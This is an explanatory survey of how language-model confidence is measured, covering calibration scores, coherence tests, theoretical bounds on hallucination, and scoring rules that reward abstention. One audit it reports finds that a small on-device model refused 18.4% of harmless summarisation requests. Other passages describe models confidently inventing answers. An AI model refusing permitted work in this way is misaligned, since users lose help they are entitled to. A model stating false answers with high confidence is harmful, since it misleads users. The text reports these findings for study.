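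The choice of bins can change both results. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 80% are correct, and 50 with confidence 0.8, of which 60% are correct. With two bins, its ECE is 0.2. With one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. In a small sample, a single answer can also change the ECE substantially. If the answer to Q6 in the running example had been wrong, the ECE would have risen from 0.133 to 0.244.

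The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between an answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. The five correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, Q6 contributes 0.16, Q8 and Q9 contribute 0.36 each, and Q7, the confident mistake about the hottest planet, contributes 0.81. The total is 1.74, almost half of it from Q7, and dividing by nine gives a Brier score of 0.193.

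AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six correct answers and three wrong ones make 18 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in ten pairs, the two are tied in seven, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in one (Q6 and Q7). The AUROC is therefore (10 + 3.5)/18, or 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving them all would leave it at 0.75 but change the model's calibration a great deal.

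### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines two quantities, which are easy to separate when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence:

Brier = Σ (n_b/N)(accuracy_b − confidence_b)² + Σ (n_b/N) × accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b).

The first term, calibration, is the square of the RMSCE and equals 0.027 here. The second term, refinement, equals 0.167. Refinement is zero if every bin contains only correct answers or only wrong ones, and it grows as the bins become more mixed, so lower values are better.

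Suppose the tester now corrects the model's confidence by replacing 0.9 with 0.833 and 0.6 with 0.333. The calibration error falls to zero, but the refinement term stays at 0.167 because each bin still contains the same mixture of right and wrong answers. AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the answers by confidence is the same.

Alternatively, the tester could give every answer a confidence of 0.667, the model's accuracy on the nine questions. This also reduces the calibration error to zero, but the correct answer to Q1 and the wrong answer to Q7 then have the same confidence.

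| Score | Original confidence | Corrected at each level | 0.667 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.133 | 0 | 0 |
| RMSCE | 0.163 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| – calibration term | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |
| – refinement term | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The constant figure has a lower calibration error than the original confidence, but its Brier score is worse. Its AUROC is 0.5, so a user could not use it to decide which answers to check.

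Corrections that keep answers in the same order of confidence are common. One of them, Platt scaling, learns from training examples how to stretch and shift confidence figures. Xia and colleagues applied it to token-based confidence on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Averaged across their models, the corrected figures were much better as probabilities, with ECE falling from 0.28 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.24. AUROC, which measures how well the figures rank answers, stayed at 0.70.

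Good overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose Q6 to Q9 are all about astronomy. The model got only one of these four right, so the constant figure of 0.667 is too high by 0.417 on them. It is too low by 0.333 on the other five questions, all of which the model got right. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make this point with a more extreme example, the set of questions a model gets wrong. Any confidence above zero is too high on that set, so an estimator could pass only if it had already identified every wrong answer. Dividing questions by topic or difficulty is a fairer test, because the tester can do it before marking the answers.

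### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety really measure general ability. For calibration, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and compared each model's accuracy with two calibration scores. They reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant better.

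| Models | Correlation of Brier score with accuracy | Correlation of RMSCE with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| chat models | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| base models, before chat training | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| image classifiers (on ImageNet) | 98.5% | 15.2% |

The refinement term explains most of the difference. Suppose the imaginary model learns that Venus is the hottest planet, so that Q7 is now correct with the same confidence of 0.9. Its accuracy on the nine answers rises from 0.667 to 0.778. Its Brier score improves from 0.193 to 0.104 because refinement falls from 0.167 to 0.074. But its RMSCE gets slightly worse, from 0.163 to 0.174, because all six answers at 0.9 are now correct and the model is underconfident about them.

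The two terms also differ in size. The refinement term is 0.24 in a bin with 60% accuracy and 0.09 in a bin with 90% accuracy, while a calibration gap of 0.1 adds only 0.01. Large differences in accuracy between models will therefore usually outweigh differences in calibration.

The refinement term is also low when almost all answers in a bin are wrong. On open questions, a model that is right 5% of the time and states a confidence of 0.05 has an excellent Brier score of about 0.05. Ren and colleagues used a version of the score that averages the squared error over all four answer options. One of the options must be correct, so a model can't get a low score by giving them all low probabilities. Suppose a calibrated model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the three options it did not choose. Its score would improve steadily from 0.188 at 25% accuracy, which is guessing, to 0.147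 at 60% and 0.047 at 90%. The correlation with accuracy may therefore be weaker on tests with open questions.

The low correlation for RMSCE, 0.20, is imprecise because Ren and colleagues analyzed only 26 chat models. With a sample of that size, it is compatible with true values from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. RMSCE is clearly not a substitute for accuracy, but the two could still be moderately related.

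Xia and colleagues found a much weaker link between the Brier score and accuracy. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Brier score and accuracy, τ was only −0.17, meaning that more accurate models tended slightly to have lower, and therefore better, Brier scores. It was 0.64 for Brier score and ECE, and 0.08 for Brier score and AUROC.

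Ren and colleagues compared models, while Xia and colleagues pooled results across 11 models and ten methods of estimating confidence. On PopQA, another question set, the average Brier score ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 depending on the method. Changing the method can greatly change a model's Brier score without changing its accuracy, which weakens the overall correlation between the two.

The Brier score is therefore a reasonable way to compare confidence methods on one model, since they all rate the same answers. When two models are compared, the better Brier score may just reflect greater accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend RMSCE instead, but a model could get an RMSCE of zero by stating its overall accuracy every time, so testers should report AUROC as well. In Xia and colleagues' PopQA results, for example, a method based on the model's attention patterns had an ECE of only 0.05 but an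 AUROC of 0.61. SAPLMA had a higher ECE, 0.14, but is much more useful for finding errors because its AUROC was 0.88.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

A confidence estimator can be well calibrated and have a high AUROC even if its confidence does not depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues showed this by simulating 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. Each answer to a question of difficulty d had a probability of 1 − d of being correct. One estimator reported a confidence of 1 − d for all ten answers. Its ECE was 0.01, its Brier score 0.17 and its AUROC 0.83.

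AUROC is high here because it compares answers to different questions, and answers to easy questions get high confidence and are usually right. This estimator would help a user decide which questions need checking. But if a model gave both "Saturn" and "Jupiter" as answers to the question about moons, the estimator would assign them the same confidence.

Xia and colleagues therefore added two tests, stability and sensitivity. Stability is high if an estimator gives the same confidence to answers with the same meaning, and sensitivity is high if it gives different confidence to answers with different meanings. Sensitivity compares the most common answer in a set of samples with the least common, and allows for variation within the most common group. Suppose an estimator gives 0.8 to both "Saturn" and "It's Saturn", and 0.3 to "Jupiter". Its stability is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.5. An estimator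 that uses only the question would also have a stability of 1, but a sensitivity of 0. Neither test requires knowing the right answer.

Across four question sets, every method had an average robustness of at least 0.86 and an average stability of at least 0.89, but none had an average sensitivity above 0.28. Stated confidence scored between 0.03 and 0.08 on sensitivity, and P(IK) necessarily scored 0 because it never uses the answer. P(IK) still had the best average ranking over the six measures that Xia and colleagues compared, which is a good reason not to choose a method by its average ranking.

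A low sensitivity score can be misleading, though. Platt scaling reduced the sensitivity of token-based confidence on TriviaQA from 0.20 to 0.05. The scaled confidence values covered a narrower range, but they kept the answers in the same order and so contained the same information about which answer was better.

Sensitivity also doesn't depend on which answer gets the higher confidence, and two wrong answers may both warrant low confidence. To check this, Xia and colleagues separated pairs of answers by whether they were correct. The sensitivity of P(True) was 0.23 when both answers were right or both were wrong, and 0.35 when only one was right. The sensitivity of the answer's token probability was 0.18 and 0.20 in the same two cases. P(True) therefore seems to respond partly to correctness, while token probability may respond mostly to other differences between answers. Xia and colleagues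 did not test agreement between samples, which did best on calibration and discrimination in Matta and colleagues' tests.

### Tests of coherence

Confidence figures are coherent if they obey the rules of probability across related questions. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the two figures can't both be right, whatever the facts are. Matta and colleagues argue that confidence figures must be coherent before anyone can treat them as probabilities. They used four main tests of coherence.

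| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | the confidence figures for all the different answers to a question add up to 1 |
| Conjunction | confidence in the answer to a two-step question equals confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step, given the first |
| Entailment | confidence in a two-step question is no higher than confidence in its second step when the prompt supplies the first answer |
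| Rewording | confidence stays the same when the question has the same meaning in different words |

They also checked whether different wordings of the same answer got the same confidence, a check similar to Xia and colleagues' stability test. Their main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, and they sampled 16 responses to each question. They compared stated confidence, P(True) and SliCK, a method that uses the share of samples that agree with an answer.

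On 1,500 SimpleQA questions, SliCK had an RMSCE of 0.251, compared with 0.778 and 0.700 for the other two methods. Its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.559 and 0.596. But it did worse than stated confidence on some of the coherence tests. It violated entailment on 31.0% of questions, compared with 4.9% for stated confidence. Its average deviation was 0.257 on conjunction and 0.163 on rewording, compared with 0.060 and 0.025.

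Stated confidence did better on these tests because most of its values were close to 1. A model that always states 1.0 passes all three tests, even if every answer is wrong. It passes the conjunction test because its figure for a two-step question equals the product of its figures for the steps (1.0 = 1.0 × 1.0), the entailment test because neither figure is higher than the other, and the rewording test because the figure never changes.

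Stated confidence and P(True) are not normalised, meaning that their values for the different answers to a question do not reliably add up to 1. For example, if 16 samples contain six different answers and the model states a confidence of 1.0 for each answer, the total is 6. On average, the total deviated from 1 by 5.055 for stated confidence and 4.132 for P(True). SliCK's values always add up to 1 because they are shares of the samples.

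No single test is enough. The constant figure of 0.667 from the running example would pass the entailment and rewording tests, but it would fail the conjunction test because 0.667 × 0.667 is 0.444, not 0.667. It would also fail the normalisation test if there were three different answers, because their probabilities would add up to 2.

### What a violation means

Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation can occur either because the model's beliefs are incoherent or because the estimator doesn't reflect them accurately. They suggest that if an estimator handles rewording well but still fails the other tests, that would be evidence that the model's beliefs are incoherent. SliCK did not handle rewording well, so its 31% violation rate can't be attributed to the model on those grounds.

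Chance could account for some of the violations. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, the share measured from 16 samples has a standard error of about 0.12, so two equal levels of confidence can easily come out in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the explanation, because the effect of rewording grew from 0.438 to 0.508 when they increased the samples from 4 to 16. But that check was about rewording and does not show how much noise contributed to the entailment result.

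The entailment test also assumes that a model's confidence should not fall when it is given a correct first step, and this assumption can fail. Suppose a tester asks the imaginary model how many Earth days the hottest planet takes to orbit the Sun. The model wrongly takes Mercury to be the hottest and answers 88 with 0.9 confidence. The tester then supplies the correct planet, Venus, and asks how long it takes. The model correctly answers 225, with 0.7 confidence. The test would count this drop as a violation, but the model made a factual error about which planet is hottest, and it is coherent to be more confident about Mercury's orbit than about Venus's.

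The same mistake would affect the conjunction test. If the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to Venus being the hottest planet, the test multiplies 0.05 by 0.7 and compares the result, 0.035, with 0.9. Restricting both tests to questions where the model gets the first step right would remove this problem. Without that restriction, some of the 31% may come from such factual errors.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) separates noise from incoherence more directly. The study tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, on 160 items, each with exactly three possible labels. The models were asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Li and colleagues estimated from repeated identical requests that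 noise alone would produce a deviation of about 0.013, so most of Jev's deviation was due to incoherence.

For Qwen, the result depended heavily on how its confidence was measured. The average deviation was 0.293 using the probability of the first token and 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities. With first-token probabilities, both a statement and its negation came out as unlikely in 196 of 480 pairs. With written probabilities, the more common fault was that both came out as likely, which happened in 47 pairs. The model and the questions about the labels were the same, so a violation rate depends on the method of measuring confidence as well as on the model.

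### Is calibration independent of coherence?

Matta and colleagues say their results suggest that calibration is "orthogonal" to coherence, or unrelated to it. Neither guarantees the other. The constant figure of 0.667 is calibrated on the nine answers but incoherent. A model can also be coherent but badly calibrated. On Q7, it might give 0.90 to Mercury, 0.07 to Venus and 0.03 to the other planets combined. These figures add up to 1, but a model that makes many mistakes like this will be overconfident.

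But some errors are failures of both coherence and calibration. In Li and colleagues' test, exactly one of the three labels is true, so coherent probabilities for them must sum to 1. Jev's summed to 1.14. They were also miscalibrated, because they averaged 0.380 when only one in three of the statements is true. Li and colleagues could detect the error without knowing which labels were correct.

Coherence is also linked mathematically to the Brier score. A model that gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation has a total squared error of 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 if it is false. Subtracting 0.15 from each probability gives the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45, which has a lower total error in both cases (0.405 if the claim is true and 0.605 if it is false).

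This guarantee applies to the two probabilities together, not to each one separately. If the claim is true, changing its probability from 0.7 to 0.55 increases the squared error on that question from 0.09 to about 0.20. Making forecasts more coherent therefore does not always improve the one a user cares about.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this link on predictions of real events. They applied ten checks, including negation and a conditional check similar to Matta and colleagues' conjunction test. They measured incoherence partly by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. This measure gives small discrepancies more weight when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 miss that total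 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second.

Forecasters with more coherent predictions generally had better Brier scores. The correlation for all the checks together was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the question set and the measure of incoherence. The conditional check had the strongest correlations, up to 0.92, although this was the highest of 40 results for individual checks. The negation check was much less reliable. Using the same measure of incoherence, its correlation was 0.60 on one question set and −0.36 on the other.

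Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more coherent and better at forecasting, which would produce some of this correlation. The forecasters were also based on models from 2024. The Brier score includes refinement as well as calibration, so the results link coherence to forecasting skill in general, not to calibration specifically. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more coherent, the forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

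Matta and colleagues found that calibration and conjunction improved together in one comparison but moved in opposite directions in another. When they told a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to think step by step, its RMSCE fell by 22%, from 0.271 to 0.212, and its conjunction deviation fell by 41%, from 0.244 to 0.144. The effect of rewording hardly changed. They also compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that had further training on human preferences. The further-trained version had a lower RMSCE (0.325, compared with 0.365), but its conjunction deviation was 15% higher and its AUROC was 0.498, which is no better than chance, compared with 0.591.

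Most of the detailed results come from one model. Matta and colleagues tested others on smaller samples. Five of these have entailment results, with violation rates from 14% to 40%. The standard errors are 7 to 9 percentage points, so each rate rests on only about 14 to 40 questions. These results suggest that violations of the test are common in other models, but the samples are too small to rank the models or to show that their coherence is unrelated to their calibration.

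There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that good calibration does not guarantee coherence. How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who only wants to know which answers to check first can rely on AUROC, even if the confidence figures break the rules of probability. A system that multiplies confidence figures along a chain of steps, or compares figures from differently worded questions, also needs them to be coherent. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different forms of question in one decision rule. Jev's probability for the same label differed by an average of 0.09 between a yes-or-no question and a choice of three, which could move an answer across a threshold.

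## Why a calibrated model can still hallucinate

A well-calibrated model can still make errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that good calibration makes some errors unavoidable in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to make them helpful or truthful.

### Facts that appear only once

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. If no training document mentions this lunch, a model cannot distinguish the true sentence from thousands of similar false ones.

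"Calibration" also has a different meaning here. In the previous section, it compared confidence in an answer with how often such answers are correct. Kalai and Vempala instead compare the probability that a model generates a statement with how often that statement appears in real documents. If a calibrated model generates each statement in a group with a probability of one in a million, each should make up, on average, one in a million of the statements in real text.

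Suppose a training set has ten documents, each reporting one lunch. One lunch appears in three documents, two lunches appear in two documents each, and three lunches appear in one document each. Three of the ten documents, or 3/10, therefore report a lunch that appears only once. Statisticians use this share, called the Good-Turing estimate, to predict how much of future text will report facts missing from the sample. If many lunches have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet. The estimate is rough with ten documents but becomes accurate with large samples.

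If 30% of future documents will report unseen lunches, a calibrated model must give about 30% of its probability to statements it has not seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods. In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

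where n is the number of training documents. A model that only repeated its ten training documents would never hallucinate, but it would give all its probability to statements that make up only 70% of real text. Its miscalibration would be at least 0.3, which cancels the 0.3 from facts seen once.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data has no errors, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala argue that errors in the data and misleading prompts would usually make hallucination worse, but they acknowledge that other features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might reduce it. They also prove a weaker bound under less demanding assumptions. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that this weaker bound becomes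 vacuous once the training set is large enough.

Even in the simplest bound, the third term can be large. A person has one true birthday and 364 possible false ones, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82. The bound would then guarantee almost nothing, even if every birthday appeared only once.

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in the training data. Titles of published articles usually appear many times, yet language models have often made up titles. Kalai and Vempala's bound does not explain this, and they suggest that the models may lack the capacity to store so many titles.

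Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 film records containing actors, directors and other details. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay well below 100% because miscalibration also rose.

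Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned language models on biographies. They deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested.

### From generating statements to classifying them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues derived a broader result by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task. A revised version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

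The task is to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from error-free training text, and half are errors chosen at random. Any base model can serve as the classifier. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ.

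Here δ measures a mild form of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of real text that those statements make up. Training a model to predict text tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could predict better just by rescaling its probabilities.

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mixture. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors, so the cut-off is 0.001 and each error makes up 0.0005 of the test. If the model gives one of them a probability above 0.001, the classifier wrongly accepts it. This adds 0.0005 to the misclassification rate and more than 0.001 to the rate at which the model generates errors. The classifier can also wrongly reject valid statements below the cut-off. A calibrated model must give statements below the cut-off about as much probability in total as they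 have in real text. If there are few valid statements, they can account for only a little of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

A model that misclassifies 10% of the statements will therefore generate errors at least 20% of the time, minus the two correction terms. Models make few spelling errors because spelling follows patterns they can learn, whereas birthdays follow no pattern. A model can also classify poorly because it represents the problem poorly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it reads tokens instead of letters. Kalai and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably by spelling words out.

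They also extend the bound for arbitrary facts to models that answer prompts, and they count "I don't know" as a valid response. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The correction for the number of possible errors is now 2/364, or about 0.005, which removes the problem with the earlier bound. Another correction, for the size of the training set, is 0.12 with a million examples and 0.005 with a billion.

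The bound still holds when the training data contains many abstentions. A base model learns how often the writers of its training text abstain, and someone who writes an obituary usually knows the person's date of birth. The model can therefore learn to state a date confidently in an obituary even when it doesn't know the date.

| Result | Main premises | Lower limit on errors | What it does not cover |
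|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala's bound | no prompts; true training data; unseen statements equally likely to be true; far more falsehoods than facts | share of facts seen once, minus miscalibration and small terms | facts that follow rules or appear repeatedly; miscalibrated models |
| Comparison with classification | true training data; prompts like those in training; far more errors than valid responses | twice the misclassification rate, minus δ and a small term | models with a large δ, including many that have learned to abstain |
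| Arbitrary facts with prompts | one randomly chosen correct answer per prompt; "I don't know" also valid | share of training examples whose prompt appears once with an answer, minus δ and small terms | facts with a pattern; models with a large δ |
| Multiple choice | exactly one valid option out of C; no abstention | 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate possible for that type of model | tests that allow abstention |

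The multiple-choice result does not depend on calibration. For example, an old type of model that uses only the previous two words can't use the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time.

### How abstention changes the problem

A model that is free to abstain can avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This is consistent with their theorem because the system's δ is large, since its output contains "I don't know" far more often than real text does. The claim that calibrated models must hallucinate therefore applies to base models, not to every system built from them.

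A model can be calibrated, in the sense of the previous section, whether or not it hallucinates. In one extreme case given by Kalai and colleagues, a model is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, so its calibration error is zero even though it hallucinates every time. In the other, a model never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration error, because it is always right and states 0% confidence.

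In the less extreme running example, correcting the model's confidence to 0.833 for six answers and 0.333 for the other three reduced its calibration error to zero, but three of the nine answers were still wrong. If the model abstains whenever its corrected confidence is below 0.5, it gives only the six answers at 0.833. Five of those are correct, so it is still perfectly calibrated on the answers it gives. Its wrong answers fall from three to one, but it also withholds its correct answer to Q6.

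### A scoring rule that rewards abstention

Scoring by accuracy alone gives a model no reason to abstain, because a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

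This can affect which model looks better. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini (20.6% vs. 16.0%). But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the rest. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate (21.8% vs. 20.2%).

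The proposed alternative sets a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and an error scores −t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper gives 2 for this case, which is a mistake.)

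In the running example, the model can either answer all nine questions it has an answer to, or only the six on which it originally stated 0.9 confidence. It abstains on Q10 in both cases and scores zero for it.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Score for all nine answers | Score for the six high-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
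| 0.75 | 3 | 6 − 9 = −3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 − 27 = −21 | 5 − 9 = −4 |

The model scores best under plain accuracy by answering everything. At the other thresholds, it scores better if it abstains on the three less confident answers, and at t = 0.9 it would score best by abstaining on everything.

The rule also penalises overconfidence. At t = 0.85, it deducts 5.67 points for each error. The model would give the six answers because its stated confidence of 0.9 is above the threshold, but only 83% of them are correct, so it would score −0.67.

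Some human exams already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose two additions. The prompt would state the confidence threshold, so that a model can adjust its behaviour, and the penalties would apply to existing benchmarks, not only to special tests of hallucination. If the threshold is hidden, no imperfect model can be best at every threshold, because different thresholds require different amounts of abstention.

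Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared ordinary answers with a method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When answers were scored on accuracy alone, with no rule in the prompt, the method lowered all four models' scores (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42). With the rule in the prompt and a penalty of 1, it raised all four (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30).

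The method also raised scores slightly when the prompt set the penalty at zero, but in that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. That result supports using a second attempt rather than abstention.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that models may ignore the penalty for errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions. The models were told that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. They typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, while their error rates stayed above 10%. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

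Kalai and colleagues' four models did abstain more as the threshold rose, perhaps because SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, which a model can more easily recognise as unfamiliar. But without the two-answer method, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The problem lies more with the models than with the scoring rule, which revealed overconfidence that plain accuracy would have hidden.

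Training may work better than instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with the same kind of reward. With a penalty of 1, its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%, but with a penalty of 20, it learned to abstain on every puzzle. On harder mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 reduced another model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but that model abstained on 34% of problems and its correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%.

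They also trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. It adjusted in the right direction but only weakly, and it did not match models trained for a single penalty. This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal, which depends on one model adapting to many thresholds.

It is also unclear who should choose the threshold. Users rarely state one, and a wrong guess about an acronym matters much less than a wrong figure for a lift's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, but argue that any threshold is fair if the test states it, and that testers can use several. Their rule also does not account for hedged answers, partially correct answers or how serious an error is.

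*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out a more basic limit, which is that a model can be confident in a wrong answer. The imaginary model is 90% confident that Mercury is the hottest planet, so at t = 0.75 it will answer Q7 and lose 3 points. A better incentive to abstain can't fix this unless the model also learns to doubt its answer.

The penalty also increases the effect of grading mistakes. If the list of accepted answers omits a correct one, a model that gives that answer loses one point under plain accuracy but four at t = 0.75, because it scores −3 instead of 1. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions or reference answers are faulty. At that rate, such mistakes could noticeably lower the score of a model that answers almost everything.

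### Use of the rule in 2026

The net score that Artificial Analysis uses is this rule at t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues also cite its use in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. They consider this score better than plain accuracy but note that a 50% threshold will not suit every use.

Researchers have taken up other parts of the argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) cites the incentive argument and reports risk together with coverage. But these are research studies and specialised scores, and Kalai and colleagues mainly wanted to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on.

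### An audit of an on-device model

A model that abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold needs a confidence figure that separates right answers from wrong ones. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested a widely used model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets developers use in apps on its devices. They reported in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* that the model's stated confidence could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

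On 2,900 factual questions from TriviaQA and a multilingual version of MMLU, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%. Its AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than chance, and its calibration error was 70.1 percentage points. Since its confidence was nearly always about 99%, this implies that only about 29% of its answers were correct. It gave wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% on 67.9% of the questions. At t = 0.75, a model like this would answer almost every question and lose many points.

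Three other small models had similar problems, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 and calibration errors between 54 and 65 points. They ran on a hosted service instead of on a device, so small differences between them and Apple's model may not reflect the models themselves.

Pandey and colleagues also gave the model 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that do not exist. The model confidently invented an answer to 69.1% of them, but it also refused 18.4% of harmless requests to summarise a text, which the other three models never did. Making it more or less willing to answer overall would therefore reduce one problem and worsen the other.

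Users had little else in the answers to help them spot errors. A classifier using 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, distinguished confident correct answers from confident errors with an AUROC of only 0.55.

Asking the model each question five times and having it abstain when the answers disagreed worked much better. In a test on 103 factual questions, the model went from 44 right and 59 wrong to 24 right and 5 wrong. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, while its coverage fell to 28.2%. Under plain accuracy this is a loss of 20 points, but at t = 0.75 the score rises from −133 to 9. The test was small, and Pandey and colleagues did not record which version of Apple's software they used, so the exact figures may not hold for later versions.

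### An audit of hedging words

Models often give no confidence figure unless asked, but they may use phrases such as "I think" or "might". *Wrong with Confidence*, a November 2026 study by Sadi and colleagues, checked whether these phrases mark errors. It compared complete and vague forms of the same questions. The five models answered fewer of the vague questions, but a larger share of the answers they gave were wrong.

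Hedging was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so about three-quarters of the errors were unhedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. The wording separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56. Treating every hedged answer as an abstention would have reduced selective risk only from about 44% to 40% across both forms of the questions.

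The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to questions that lacked information and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. They mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27 of their 471 answers to the incomplete questions. A user who asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" would therefore usually get either a request for clarification or an answer about a chief the model did not name.

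The hedging figures depend on how raters classified the wording. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category instead of counting them as hedges, so some "unhedged" errors contained a mild qualification. Their two raters agreed only moderately on this classification at first, but agreed completely after they reread the definitions and rescored the responses.

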